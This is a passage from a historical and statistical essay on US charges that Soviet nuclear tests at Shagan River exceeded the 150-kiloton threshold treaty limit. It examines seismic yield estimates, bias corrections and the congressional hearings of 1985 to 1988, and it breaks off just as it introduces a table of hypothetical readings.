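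The summary of the 23 December 1985 report stated that the Soviet Union "has likely violated provisions of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty". The detailed finding still used the phrases "a number of tests" and "a likely violation".

### The argument from rising magnitudes

The simplest argument for a violation is that the largest tests at Shagan River had magnitudes half a unit above that of a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The strength of this argument depends entirely on how much one subtracts from the Shagan River magnitudes to correct for the magnitude bias between the two sites.

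The Heritage Foundation had a better argument that did not depend on the bias. Waves from two explosions at the same site cross the same mantle and lose the same share of their energy, so the bias cancels when one test is compared with the other. An analyst who cannot tell whether a Soviet test was 100 or 200 kilotons may still be able to tell that it was twice as large as the one before.

The paper estimated that the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were at 300 or more. If the later ones were within the limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing below 75 kilotons, less than half of what the treaty allowed. The paper argued that such restraint "strains credulity" for a government with a record of pushing agreements to their limits.

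The ratio may have been even larger. A rise in magnitude from 5.8 to 6.2 multiplies the yield by 3.2 on Evernden and Marsh's curve and by 2.3 on the steeper line considered earlier. Random scatter among stations is much too small to explain the rise, so something had changed at Shagan River.

The Heritage Foundation also thought that the Soviets had a strong motive to exceed the limit. In the late 1970s they deployed new versions of three long-range missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, with warheads in the megaton range. The foundation thought it unlikely that they would have done so without testing well above 150 kilotons. A future generation of warheads for destroying American missile silos would give them further reason to test above the limit. Reagan wrote in 1987 that such tests would let the Soviets develop advanced weapons with proportionately higher yields than the United States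 could.

*U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a 1982 newspaper column by Jack Anderson, gave a more conspiratorial version. It reported that American scientists had secretly changed their method in 1978 (other accounts say 1977), in effect doubling the size of explosion that counted as legal. When the Soviets then doubled the size of their tests, intelligence experts suspected a leak to the Kremlin "at the highest levels". The coincidence is striking, but the Soviets knew the yields of their own devices and did not need a stolen American formula to tell when they had reached 150 kilotons.

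The Heritage Foundation conceded that one could not disprove Soviet compliance "in a purely scientific" way and called full compliance technically plausible, though extremely unlikely in practice. It argued that because the government had already halved its estimates once, the uncertainty would have to approach a factor of four for the Soviets to be in the clear. This argument mistakenly treats the halving as a concession to the Soviets. The halving corrected a known bias and did not make the estimates more uncertain.

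### Other explanations for the rise

The argument establishes only the ratio between the yields of the two groups of tests. The Heritage Foundation decided which group was near 150 kilotons by considering what the Soviets would plausibly have done. The Soviets had reasons to start with low yields.

One possible explanation for the larger magnitudes at Shagan River, in Kazakhstan, is that the Soviets moved tests there from Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of their largest explosions. Before 1976 they had good reason to keep big tests on a remote island. Once both sites had the same ceiling of 150 kilotons, the larger of the permitted tests could just as well take place at Shagan River. Magnitudes there would then rise even if the largest yield that Soviet designers were using stayed the same. Someone looking only at Shagan River would mistake the move for a new policy of bigger tests.

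Another reply is that magnitudes at the site followed a similar pattern before the treaty, when there was no 150-kiloton limit to test first and then exceed. If magnitudes rise and fall with the weapons programme anyway, a rise two years after March 1976 is poor evidence of a decision about the treaty.

Soviet designers had rushed to test their large warheads before the limit took effect in March 1976, so they may have had little need for tests near 150 kilotons immediately afterwards. The earlier testing also answers much of the argument based on the new missiles. The Heritage Foundation itself complained that the United States had to use older designs for its MX and Trident II warheads because it had tested only those at full yield before the limit. The Soviets could have armed the SS-18 in the same way, and American planners assumed that they had conducted similar tests.

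None of this proves that the later tests were legal. That depends on their absolute yields, and estimating those requires a correction for bias. With a correction of 0.35, a magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to 73 kilotons and 6.2 to 230. With 0.45 the figures are 55 and 173, and with 0.50 they are 47 and 150. Every correction that the physical evidence supported put the early tests in the range that the Heritage Foundation found incredible. It still left the very largest of the later tests at or above the limit, and a change of a few hundredths of a magnitude unit in the correction changed the estimated excess.

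### The CIA changes its method, January 1986

By the mid-1980s members of Congress were asking how the government estimated the yields of Soviet tests. In August 1985 the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees asked the director of the CIA for copies of studies on the subject (Hamilton and Fascell, 1985, *Letter William J. Casey from Lee H. Hamilton and Dante B. Fascell*). According to a note on the agency's routing slip, some of the studies were still going on.

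Five months later the CIA adopted a new method of estimating Soviet yields. The public learned of the change from the *New York Times*. *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986) reported that the agency had concluded the United States had been exaggerating the yields. Two panels of experts from outside the government, one working for the Air Force and the other for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, had suggested the change. Specialists had questioned whether the old method took enough account of the geological differences between the two countries.

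Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed the move, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for evaluating Soviet testing. If he was right, they were not a sound basis for accusing the Soviet Union either, and the public case consisted of little else. His objection would have been a reason to withdraw the charge or to rest it on other evidence, such as satellite photographs, but it makes little sense as an argument for keeping the older, higher seismic estimates.

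The CIA went ahead despite Perle and an unfriendly climate. Senator Jesse Helms had written to the agency's director the previous autumn to complain of its "long-standing habit" of underestimating Soviet intentions and capabilities. Gordon suggests that the CIA was freer to revise its figures than the Pentagon's intelligence service because it served many parts of the government and Congress, and so did not depend on one customer with a stake in the answer.

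The new procedures lowered the estimates by about 20 percent. On Evernden and Marsh's curve this is equivalent to subtracting a further 0.08 from each magnitude, which would raise the correction from 0.2 to about 0.28. That was a step in the right direction, but a short one:

| Actual bias | Average estimate of a 150-kiloton Soviet test, 1977 correction | The same after the 20 percent reduction |
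|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 231 kilotons | 185 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 308 kilotons | 246 kilotons |

If the actual bias was 0.35 and the rest of the factor of two was random scatter, about 72 percent of the estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons would still have been above the limit, down from 89 percent before the change.

Some Soviet tests therefore still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, though according to Gordon, seismologists generally regarded the excess as within the range of uncertainty. The figures narrowly support this view, since the estimate for a magnitude of 6.2 falls from 355 kilotons, more than twice the limit, to about 284, just under twice the limit.

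### Repeating the charge in 1987 and 1988

The administration left the finding unchanged after the change of method. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) told Congress in March that the government had spent the past year reviewing both the Soviet tests and its own ways of estimating their yields. He quoted the finding of December 1985 and added: "At present, with our existing knowledge of this complex topic, that finding stands." He promised to update it when the studies were complete, and expected them to provide a "somewhat improved basis" for judging past compliance.

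The government thus stood by a finding it had reached a few weeks before the CIA lowered its estimates. Reagan did not mention the reduction. He said that ambiguities and "significant verification difficulties" would continue, and took them to show that the treaty needed better verification measures. By then the administration was using the uncertainty both to qualify its accusation and to argue for renegotiating the treaty's verification terms.

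A small change also made the legal paragraph less clear. The 1984 report explained the allowance for slight breaches by the difficulty of "predicting" a test's yield, which is a problem for the device's designers. The 1987 version referred instead to the difficulty of "estimating" the yield. A reader could take this to mean that the allowance already covered errors in measurement from abroad, which it did not.

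The next report, in December 1987, contains no finding on the threshold treaty. In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President of the Senate* (1987), Reagan postponed the subject, citing significant progress on the technical questions, and said he expected no update before the following spring. He also disclosed that the United States had raised a concern with the Soviets about one of the tests they had carried out since ending an 18-month moratorium in February 1987.

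William Burns, a retired major general who now directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the update in testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs on 28 June 1988. Van der Vink and Paine quote him as saying that the administration had again concluded, after careful deliberation, that there had been a "likely violation", and that "the totality of evidence strengthens the previous findings". The administration had become more confident in the charge, even though the review had begun after outside experts persuaded the CIA that its estimates were too high, and a series of other reviews had found no technical basis for the charge.

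Asked for his reasoning, Burns said the aim was to verify "beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union is complying". He said the United States could not yet do so, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were in violation.

Burns's reasoning treats the inability to clear a test as evidence of a violation. Suppose that "reasonable doubt" means one chance in forty. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, an American analyst could then clear a Soviet test only if its estimated yield was 75 kilotons or less. A legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would produce an estimate that low only about once in forty times, even if the Americans had the bias exactly right. The other thirty-nine estimates would all support a finding of likely violation, and poorer instruments would make the accusation more certain. The United States had decided in 1976 to test at design yields up to the full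 150 kilotons, so it could not have met this standard if the Soviets had applied it with equally uncertain measurements.

A more defensible position, close to what Burns said, is that a government might reasonably refuse to ratify a treaty until it can verify compliance, and for that purpose leave the burden of proof with the other side. But to support that policy, it would have been enough to say "we cannot confirm that they are complying", without claiming that the Soviets had "likely" violated the treaty. By van der Vink and Paine's dating, the two governments exchanged the long-delayed calibration data in the same month that Burns testified.

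The United States maintained the charge after that exchange too. On 2 December 1988 the White House announced that its latest report reaffirmed "our 1987 findings of Soviet violations or probable violation" of a list of agreements that included the threshold treaty. The statement does not separately mention the ambiguities that had taken up half of the original finding (Reagan Library, 1988).

### The Soviet response

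The Soviet government had rejected the accusation since Carter's first private protests, and it continued to do so when the United States made the accusation in public reports, saying that it was observing the 150-kiloton limit. When details of the December 1985 report appeared in the press, the official news agency TASS dismissed the report's nine allegations, including tests over the limit, as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" about "so-called violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

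These denials persuaded only people already inclined to believe them. U.S. senators told Reagan in their *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* that Soviet denials, including those about the "nuclear testing bans", were "deceptive and duplicitous". Reagan complained in 1987 that Moscow had not explained itself well enough to ease American concerns. His complaint had some merit. The treaty did not oblige the Soviets to hand over calibration yields before ratification, but nothing prevented them from doing so, and two credible yields from Shagan River would have been more persuasive than any statement by TASS. The Americans might not have believed the numbers, however. The Heritage Foundation had warned in advance that the exchange of data could become "a legitimized channel for Soviet misinformation".

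In September 1988 TASS turned the American accusation around in a report headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". Soviet scientists had come to Nevada to watch the Americans measure a US test with CORRTEX, an on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. CORRTEX gave a yield above 150 kilotons. American officials replied that the test was within the limit. TASS agreed, reporting that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

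## Independent estimates of Soviet yields, 1982 to 1988

Whether the largest Soviet tests appeared to comply with the treaty depended on the bias correction, which nobody could check directly while the Soviet Union kept its yields secret. In the 1980s, seismologists outside the government tried to avoid the correction by first estimating yields from Rayleigh waves with a 20-second period, which hot mantle hardly affects. They then compared the results with the P waves.

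The motion of these waves decreases exponentially with depth, so little of it reaches the absorbent mantle, and their low frequency also reduces absorption. The difference in t* that cuts a P wave to 44 percent of its amplitude would leave a 20-second wave with 96 percent, lowering its magnitude by less than 0.02.

With this method, the analyst no longer has to assume a value for the bias, but does have to assume that explosions of equal yield in hard rock produce Rayleigh waves of equal size anywhere in the world. The second assumption is safer because seismologists could test it on explosions of announced yield at several sites.

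### How stressed rock distorts the surface waves

The main objection to estimating yields from surface waves was tectonic release. Most rock carries some natural stress, which Evernden and Marsh put at 10 to 100 bars in earthquake regions. An explosion leaves a ball of shattered rock with no strength, and the stressed rock around it shifts. The shift acts like a small earthquake, and its Rayleigh waves can add to those of the explosion or partly cancel them.

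At Shagan River they mostly cancelled. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports that the stress there acted mainly like a thrust fault, in which one block of rock rides up over another, and that this made Ms too low. Analysts who ignored the effect would have underestimated Soviet yields. Some people suspected that this had happened with the large tests after 1976, but Evernden and Marsh wrote in 1987 that specialists generally saw no evidence of it.

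Since strong Love waves are the sign of released stress, Sykes used the ratio of Love-wave to Rayleigh-wave amplitude, LQ/LR, to correct the magnitude:

Ms + B (LQ/LR) = 2.16 + 0.97 log Y

Sykes's 1991 report prints the ratio inverted, but that would make the correction grow as the Love waves vanished. With B at 0.43 and no Love waves, an Ms of 4.27 gives 150 kilotons. If the Love waves are 30 percent as large as the Rayleigh waves, the same Ms gives just over 200 kilotons, and at 60 percent it gives about 276. Sykes did not apply the formula above 60 percent, because the analyst must then fully reconstruct the forces at the source.

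The correction can nearly double a yield, so the value of B must be reliable. The figure of 0.43 came from a few Shagan River explosions for which other researchers had published such reconstructions. Sykes later obtained 0.45 using more explosions, but his method was somewhat circular because it relied partly on yields from P waves. He also did the calculation in the other direction, starting from 0.43, and arrived at almost the same relation between mb and yield.

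### Seven tests of nearly the same size

In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University determined P-wave magnitudes (mb) and surface-wave magnitudes (Ms) for the larger Soviet tests from the start of the treaty limit in 1976 through 1982. They calculated yields from Ms only for explosions at the Kazakh site that had released little or no tectonic stress. They combined those yields with the mb values of the same explosions to derive an mb-yield relation for the site. They could then use this relation for other tests there, including those whose surface waves were too distorted to give reliable yields.

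This procedure estimates the bias by comparing the Kazakh relation with the one for Nevada. Sykes and Cifuentes found, as others had, that the bias was large. They also found that the seven largest Soviet explosions had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons.

The seven yields are close to one another, which suggests that the Soviets were observing some limit, since weapon designers with no ceiling would have little reason to stop at the same yield seven times. This inference doesn't require a calibrated site, because an error in the bias would move all seven yields together and leave them bunched. The bunching could not show that the limit was 150 kilotons rather than, say, 180, and that figure depended on the surface waves.

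Sykes measured Love and Rayleigh waves with periods of 18 to 21 seconds at stations in Eurasia. He used only paths that lay entirely or almost entirely on the continent, because continental edges disturb surface waves. With one exception, suitable digital records of Shagan River tests began only in late 1978. Yields estimated from surface-wave magnitude (Ms) also scattered considerably more than those from P waves. Surface waves were therefore good for establishing the average level of yields at the site but rather poor for measuring a single test, and the reverse was true of P waves.

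The Office of Technology Assessment published later calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986:

| Date of test | Yield from mb alone (kilotons) | Yield averaged from mb and Ms (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | no Ms |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | no Ms |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | no Ms |
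| 27 October 1984 | 140 | no Ms |

The P-wave yields average 152.7 kilotons, with a standard deviation of 13.4. The Office also gave an average of 149.7 kilotons for P waves and surface waves together, with a standard deviation of 8.8. The smaller deviation is less of an improvement than it looks, because the combined figure for four of the six tests is just the P-wave yield. The P-wave yields are also not a separate check on the surface-wave yields, because Sykes and colleagues used a bias of 0.35 to make the two agree.

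Congressional sources thought the test of 14 September 1980 had yielded around 700 kilotons, but the table lists it at 150. Random scatter could not plausibly account for such a large difference, so most of it must come from how the two sides converted magnitude into yield.

Three of the six P-wave yields are above 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a state testing at the limit. The highest, 176 kilotons, is 1.17 times the limit, a difference well within the random error of a single P-wave estimate. The individual yields are less reliable than the average. In 1991, after allowing for differences within the Shagan River site and adding Lg waves, Sykes put the test of 27 October 1984 at 170 kilotons.

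### The remaining 25 kilotons

Evernden and Marsh took the magnitudes that Sykes and Cifuentes had published for 33 Soviet explosions, some at Semipalatinsk and some on Novaya Zemlya, and calculated each yield twice. For P waves they used their Nevada curve. For surface waves they used a formula for hard rock anywhere:

log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

Without a bias correction, yields estimated from P waves were three to four times as large as those estimated from surface waves. When Evernden and Marsh plotted the two sets of yields against each other on logarithmic scales, the points scattered around a straight line with a slope of about one. The P-wave yields were therefore too high by roughly the same factor for small and large explosions, so subtracting a single number from every mb could bring the two sets into agreement. On their curve, a factor of three corresponds to 0.38 magnitude units and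 a factor of four to 0.48.

The government's 1977 correction of 0.2 left the P-wave yields too high. A correction of 0.35 fitted Novaya Zemlya well, and 0.45 fitted Semipalatinsk better, in agreement with the estimate from travel times.

Even with 0.45, five large explosions at Semipalatinsk had estimated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons, with a mean of about 175. Random error does not easily explain this. Evernden and Marsh estimated that if all five had the same yield, the standard deviation of the mean was only 5 to 10 kilotons, so 175 was at least two and a half standard deviations above the limit. A systematic error of about 0.05 in magnitude would account for the excess. They expected to find one, partly because they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. That is a judgement about motive, and the seismology alone did not rule out a small breach.

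Sykes and Cifuentes had got yields close to 150 kilotons from the same magnitudes. The difference between the two analyses appears to come mostly from their formulas. An Ms of 4.27 gives 150 kilotons on Sykes and Cifuentes's line but 180 on Evernden and Marsh's. The P-wave formulas differ as well. Sykes's later relation for the south-western part of Shagan River, which incorporates a bias of 0.35, is

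mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

It gives a yield of about 150 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's curve, with a correction of 0.35, gives 230 kilotons for the same magnitude.

A value for the bias is of little use without the magnitude-yield curve that goes with it. Subtracting 0.35 from Sykes's relation gives the corresponding line for Nevada, where a 150-kiloton explosion would have an mb of about 5.85. Evernden and Marsh put it at 5.70. Sykes also pointed out that a bias of 0.3 to 0.4 applies to explosions in the same type of rock. Most American tests took place in softer rock than that at Shagan River, and for those he put the overall difference at 0.4 to 0.5. Some of the apparent disagreement over whether the bias was 0.35 or 0.45 was therefore about which Nevada explosions to compare with the Soviet ones.

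The two analyses used the same seismic magnitudes, so their agreement on a large bias is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be. But neither supported the idea that the Soviets had been testing at 300 kilotons.

### What combining the waves could and could not fix

Surface waves could also reduce the random error of an individual yield estimate. To do this, researchers increasingly replaced Ms with the seismic moment, a measure of the strength of the forces at the explosion, estimated from the recorded surface waves. The calculation can separate the outward push of the explosion from the earthquake-like motion of the surrounding rock. In *Estimation of Scalar Moments from Explosion-Generated Surface Waves*, a study sponsored by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Stevens (1985) used Rayleigh waves to estimate moments for 40 explosions in Nevada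 and 18 in East Kazakhstan.

The agency's researchers compared the errors of mb, the Lg magnitude and the seismic moment for Nevada explosions, whose yields were known. They found that they could treat the random errors as statistically independent, meaning that an explosion that looked too large in P waves was no more likely than any other to look too large in Lg waves.

The best average of independent measurements gives each a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. Since a factor of uncertainty F describes errors in the logarithm of yield, the standard deviation is proportional to ln F. The combined factor therefore follows from

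1/(ln F)² = 1/(ln F₁)² + 1/(ln F₂)² + 1/(ln F₃)²

| Measure | Factor of uncertainty | ln F | 1/(ln F)² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mb | 1.45 | 0.372 | 7.24 | 59% |
| Lg magnitude | 1.74 | 0.554 | 3.26 | 27% |
| Seismic moment | 2.13 | 0.756 | 1.75 | 14% |
| All three | 1.33 | 0.286 | 12.25 | 100% |

For a 150-kiloton explosion, P-wave magnitude (mb) alone would give an estimate between 103 and 218 kilotons 95% of the time. Combining the three measures narrows this range to between 113 and 200 kilotons. The gain is useful but modest, because mb was already by far the most precise of the three in Nevada.

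At an uncalibrated site, the average can still be wrong. If all three measures overstate every yield at Shagan River by 20 percent, so does the average, because the weights add up to one. If only the P-wave yields are wrong, the other two measures reduce the error without removing it. For example, a bias correction that is too small by 0.15 makes P-wave yields 54 percent too high on Evernden and Marsh's curve. With the Nevada weights, the combined estimate would still be about 29 percent too high.

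Estimating yields from Lg waves and seismic moment requires formulas that are correct for the Soviet site. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the Nevada formulas for both methods needed adjustments for that site, and that these adjustments were still unknown. An analyst could choose adjustments that make the Lg and seismic moment yields match the P-wave yields, but this would carry any error in the P-wave yields into the other two estimates.

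The Office estimated that combining the three measures would reduce the uncertainty at Shagan River from the usual factor of two to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 for explosions near 150 kilotons. The random part would be a factor of 1.33, the same as in Nevada. If the rest is an independent error in the site corrections, that error is a factor of between about 1.33 and 1.45, or 0.10 to 0.13 in mb, which is roughly the difference between the rival biases of 0.35 and 0.45. The Office thought that with calibration, seismologists could reach a factor of 1.3 in Kazakhstan as well.

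### The argument from weapon design and testing patterns

Evernden and Marsh also made an argument about yields that did not rely on surface waves from Soviet tests. If yield estimates were not corrected for bias, early Soviet testing seemed to include almost no primaries, the small first stages of thermonuclear weapons. They extended this argument by comparing the whole Soviet testing programme with the American one.

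To make the comparison they needed the yields of American tests, few of which the government had declassified. It had, however, announced the depth of nearly every Nevada explosion. Larger explosions need deeper burial, and for tests with both figures public, Evernden and Marsh found that American engineers usually followed a simple rule:

depth in feet = 450 × Y^(1/3)

By this rule, a 10-kiloton device is buried about 970 feet deep and a 150-kiloton device about 2,390 feet. Estimating yield from depth is risky for any one test, since a device buried 10 percent deeper than the rule requires will seem a third larger than it is. Evernden and Marsh claimed only that the rule gave the overall pattern of yields. They checked their results against a distribution of actual yields for 1980 to 1984 that Ray Kidder of Livermore had published. The peaks of the two distributions differed in shape, but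 the numbers of high-yield and low-yield tests were similar.

Statements from the American weapons laboratories gave some support to the idea that primaries were small. According to Evernden and Marsh, the laboratories' representatives repeatedly said between 1965 and 1970 that designers could develop full-yield weapons without testing above 10 to 20 kilotons.

For the later years, Evernden and Marsh used a bias of 0.45. With that bias, Soviet tests from 1976 to 1980 resembled American ones from 1965 to 1969, and Soviet tests from 1981 to 1985 resembled American ones from 1976 to 1980, in each case without the high yields that the treaty prohibited. They concluded that Soviet weapon development was following American development five to ten years behind. The comparison adds little to the case for the bias because they had already assumed 0.45 to make it, and some resemblance is easy to find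 when one country's tests can be matched with the other's from a different period.

A narrower version, which Evernden and Marsh credited to Sykes, concerned the large missile warheads that the Soviets deployed between 1973 and 1976. Leaked CIA estimates based on non-seismic evidence put their yields at 300 to 600 kilotons, while the Heritage Foundation had put them in the megaton range. Before the limit took effect, the Soviets set off five explosions of very similar size at Novaya Zemlya, with an mb of 6.4 to 6.5. A correction of 0.2 gives yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, a range in which the Soviets had no known warhead. Evernden and Marsh estimated that a correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kilotons and a correction of 0.4 gives 300 to 400, which fits the intelligence estimates.

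The pattern argument assumes that Soviet designers worked much as American ones did and, for the missile warheads, that they tested at full yield. Evernden and Marsh believed that physics and military need left little choice. That is reasonable for two-stage weapons in general, but the result would change if the Soviet programme favoured larger primaries or reduced-yield tests. The warhead comparison also concerns Novaya Zemlya, where the bias may differ from that at Shagan River. The argument is therefore weak evidence for choosing between bias values of 0.35 and 0.45, the range in which compliance with the treaty was in doubt.

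### The Livermore and Defense Intelligence Agency reviews

Lawrence Livermore, which designed American nuclear warheads, had reached a similar view of Soviet compliance before the government made its formal charge. In 1983 Marsh published extracts from letters by Michael May and Warren Heckrotte of Livermore. May wrote that the laboratory had concluded in internal documents that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating on the threshold treaty. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, repeated that assessment to Congress in 1985.

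Livermore then carried out extensive statistical studies of estimated yields at Soviet test sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the studies found that the Soviets were observing a yield limit and that the best estimate of it was consistent with 150 kilotons. Milo Nordyke, who led Livermore's treaty verification programme, reported this conclusion to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February 1987.

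Studies of this kind examine the whole distribution of estimates. If a state observes a yield limit, its largest tests should cluster at the limit, with estimates scattered above and below it by about the known measurement error. Some estimates should be too high for that error to explain if the state sometimes tests well above the limit. The Office noted that, with a bias below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimates above 150 kilotons, and that the same method put about as many American tests above that level.

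Sykes's later yield estimates for Shagan River also clustered, most clearly around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. Kidder's figures for American tests had a similar peak somewhat below 150 kilotons, partly because the United States was testing strategic warheads at reduced yield to stay within the treaty. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), Sykes and Davis argued that complying with the treaty had also restrained Soviet warhead development.

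Livermore's conclusion is more credible because institutional interest is a poor explanation for it. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits. A finding of compliance removed one of the main arguments against such limits. However, "consistent with 150 kilotons" also allows for a Soviet ceiling slightly above that, which a statistical study using magnitudes from an uncalibrated site cannot rule out.

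The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, convened its own panel, which met three times in August and September 1985. Its declassified report, *Review Panel on Determination of Yields of Foreign Underground Nuclear Tests*, has most of its numbers blacked out. The panel found that yield estimation had advanced impressively but that significant uncertainties remained. It also noted that the relation between yield and magnitude could differ between parts of the same test site, as Sykes later found at Shagan River.

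The panel examined craters and other surface damage as an alternative to seismology. If an explosion of a given yield leaves a crater only when it is shallower than some critical depth, a satellite photograph showing whether a crater formed would set a bound on the yield. Some investigators had used this reasoning to argue that a quantity, apparently the bias correction, should be lowered instead of raised, which would have made the Soviet tests look even larger. The panel did not accept the argument, because it was unsure that a sharp critical depth existed in hard rock and American data were thinnest where the answer mattered. These doubts also weaken the inference that the cracked and sunken ground after the September 1980 test showed a yield above the limit.

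The panel was more definite about the argument that new Soviet missiles must have required illegal tests. The re-entry vehicles that carried the warheads of two missiles first flown in 1973 and 1974 were very similar in size and shape to those of later models, so a common warhead, or one with small modifications, could have served them all. The panel concluded that the apparent gap between the yields of Soviet tests and those of deployed warheads had no significance.

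According to a letter that Batzel sent to Senator Claiborne Pell in 1987, the panel considered seismic evidence the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields near 150 kilotons. But it wrote that available technology was not precise enough to decide the matter "in a legalistic manner", and it saw no prospect of much better estimates unless the United States could verify for itself calibration explosions at the Soviet sites. The panel did not regard this uncertainty as a great danger to national security, because a small improvement in a missile's accuracy did as much against a hardened target as a considerable increase in yield. It thought the most important point was that the United States could not monitor the existing agreement precisely, and recommended that the president "be so advised".

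## What a "factor of two" said about cheating: the 1987 hearings and the 1988 congressional study

In January 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee took up the threshold treaty again, and its members wanted to know whether seismometers could measure Soviet tests well enough. Robert Barker, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy and the leader of the American side in the negotiations on test limits, testified on 13 January that seismic estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two. A Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons, he said, "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons", or as low as 75. On 26 February he repeated the explanation to the Armed Services Committee, which also heard Milo Nordyke report Livermore's finding on Soviet compliance that day.

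Barker's numbers were right, but the 95 percent applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons. He attached it to the two ends, and a senator could easily have concluded that a test estimated at 150 kilotons had very probably yielded 300. The Office of Technology Assessment made this complaint in its May 1988 study and calculated how often a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less. The estimate would have to be too low by at least a factor of two. Since 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield and the rest are equally divided between high and low, this happens about once in 40 times. Two 300-kiloton tests would both be estimated at 150 or less about once in 1,600 times, and three about once in 64,000.

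The Heritage Foundation had used the factor of two more carefully in 1984, when it reported critics' view that a 150-kiloton test would occasionally look like 300 kilotons and occasionally like 75. "Occasionally" is a fair word for one time in 40. But a 150-kiloton test that looks like 75 is legal, and a treaty monitor should worry instead about a 300-kiloton test that looks like 150.

The Office's figures are somewhat too reassuring. Barker was talking about the actual yield when the reading is 150, while the Office calculated the chance of a low reading when the actual yield is 300. Suppose an analyst thinks yields of 150 and 300 kilotons are equally likely before a test, and the reading is exactly 150. That reading is 6.8 times as likely from the smaller explosion as from the larger, so the chance that the test was really 300 kilotons is about one in eight, which is well above one in 40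 but far below 95 percent.

A bigger problem with the figure of 1 in 1,600 is that multiplying 1/40 by 1/40 is correct only if the two errors are independent. The Office itself attributed most of the uncertainty at the Soviet site to the bias correction, which is the same for every test. If the random part of the uncertainty is a factor of 1.45, as it was for P waves in Nevada, the shared part must be a factor of about 1.8 to bring the total to two. On those assumptions, two 300-kiloton tests would both be measured at 150 kilotons or less about once in 120 times, and three about once in 200. Each additional test still makes it less likely that the cheating would go undetected, but by much less than the Office's numbers suggest. The Office also warned that the bell curve is unreliable far from its centre, which is another reason not to take the figure of 1 in 64,000 for three tests literally.

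### What a cheater could count on

In 1987 the Defense Department made a broader claim, which van der Vink and Paine quote. It argued that Soviet missile warheads had become smaller since 1974, and that most of those on intercontinental missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons. It concluded that a violation at 300 to 450 kilotons could therefore be militarily useful, and that the ability to conduct such tests "at least occasionally, cannot be denied the Soviets".

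This point has some merit. A cheater needs only a reading that the Americans could not distinguish from that of a legal test, and with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a legal test at the 150-kiloton limit can read as high as about 300. If the United States accused the Soviets only when a reading exceeded that level, a single 300-kiloton test would escape accusation half the time.

The Office of Technology Assessment recognised this argument but called it one-sided, because it considers only the errors that help the cheater. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had asked Nordyke at a Foreign Relations hearing whether a state that set out to test at 300 kilotons might be measured at 450. Nordyke agreed that an explosion of 300 or 350 kilotons could very well look like 450 or 500, and that the evader had to take this into account. With a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test would be measured above 450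 about one time in eight. A legal test at 150 would be measured that high only about one time in a thousand, so such a reading would be very hard to explain away. Over five tests at 300 kilotons, the chance of at least one reading above 450 is about even, and the chance that all five readings fall below 300 is one in 32.

Those odds assume that the error is entirely random. A state cannot plan around random error, because it learns which way the error went only after the explosion, if at all. But a systematic error repeats. Suppose the Americans subtracted 0.45 from each magnitude when the true bias was 0.35. On Evernden and Marsh's curve, this would lower every yield estimate by a quarter. A 200-kiloton test would be measured at 150 on average, so a government that knew of the error could test at 200 indefinitely.

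The Soviets knew the yields of their own devices and could look up the magnitudes that foreign stations published, so they could have worked out the true magnitude-yield curve for Shagan River. But they would also have needed to know the curve and correction the Americans were using, which were secret. The Office added that the United States had several methods of estimating yields, with errors that were only partly correlated, so a state that had learned to distort the estimates from one method might not be able to distort those from the others.

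Most importantly, a state can exploit a systematic error only if the other side underestimates its yields, and then only up to the size of the error. The bias correction of 1977 produced overestimates instead, so it gave the Soviets no room to cheat and made their legal tests look like violations.

The Office conceded that one or two small breaches could go undetected because of the uncertainty in the measurements. Even if the Americans detected them, the Soviets could claim they were the slight, unintended breaches that both governments had agreed to tolerate. The Office advised taking this into account when choosing a threshold, so that small violations would not fall in a range that either side thought particularly sensitive.

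### Ten tests at the limit

Hypothetical tests with known yields make it easiest to see what a set of readings can prove. The tests here assume a factor of uncertainty of 1.5, which most seismologists in 1988 thought achievable at Shagan River without calibration. The error is log-normal, so the natural logarithm of a reading follows a bell curve around the natural logarithm of the true yield, with a standard deviation of ln 1.5 divided by 1.96, or 0.207.

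The middle column of the table gives typical readings for ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, sorted by size. Each entry is the average reading for that rank, calculated on the logarithmic scale. The right-hand column gives the same for ten tests at 200 kilotons.

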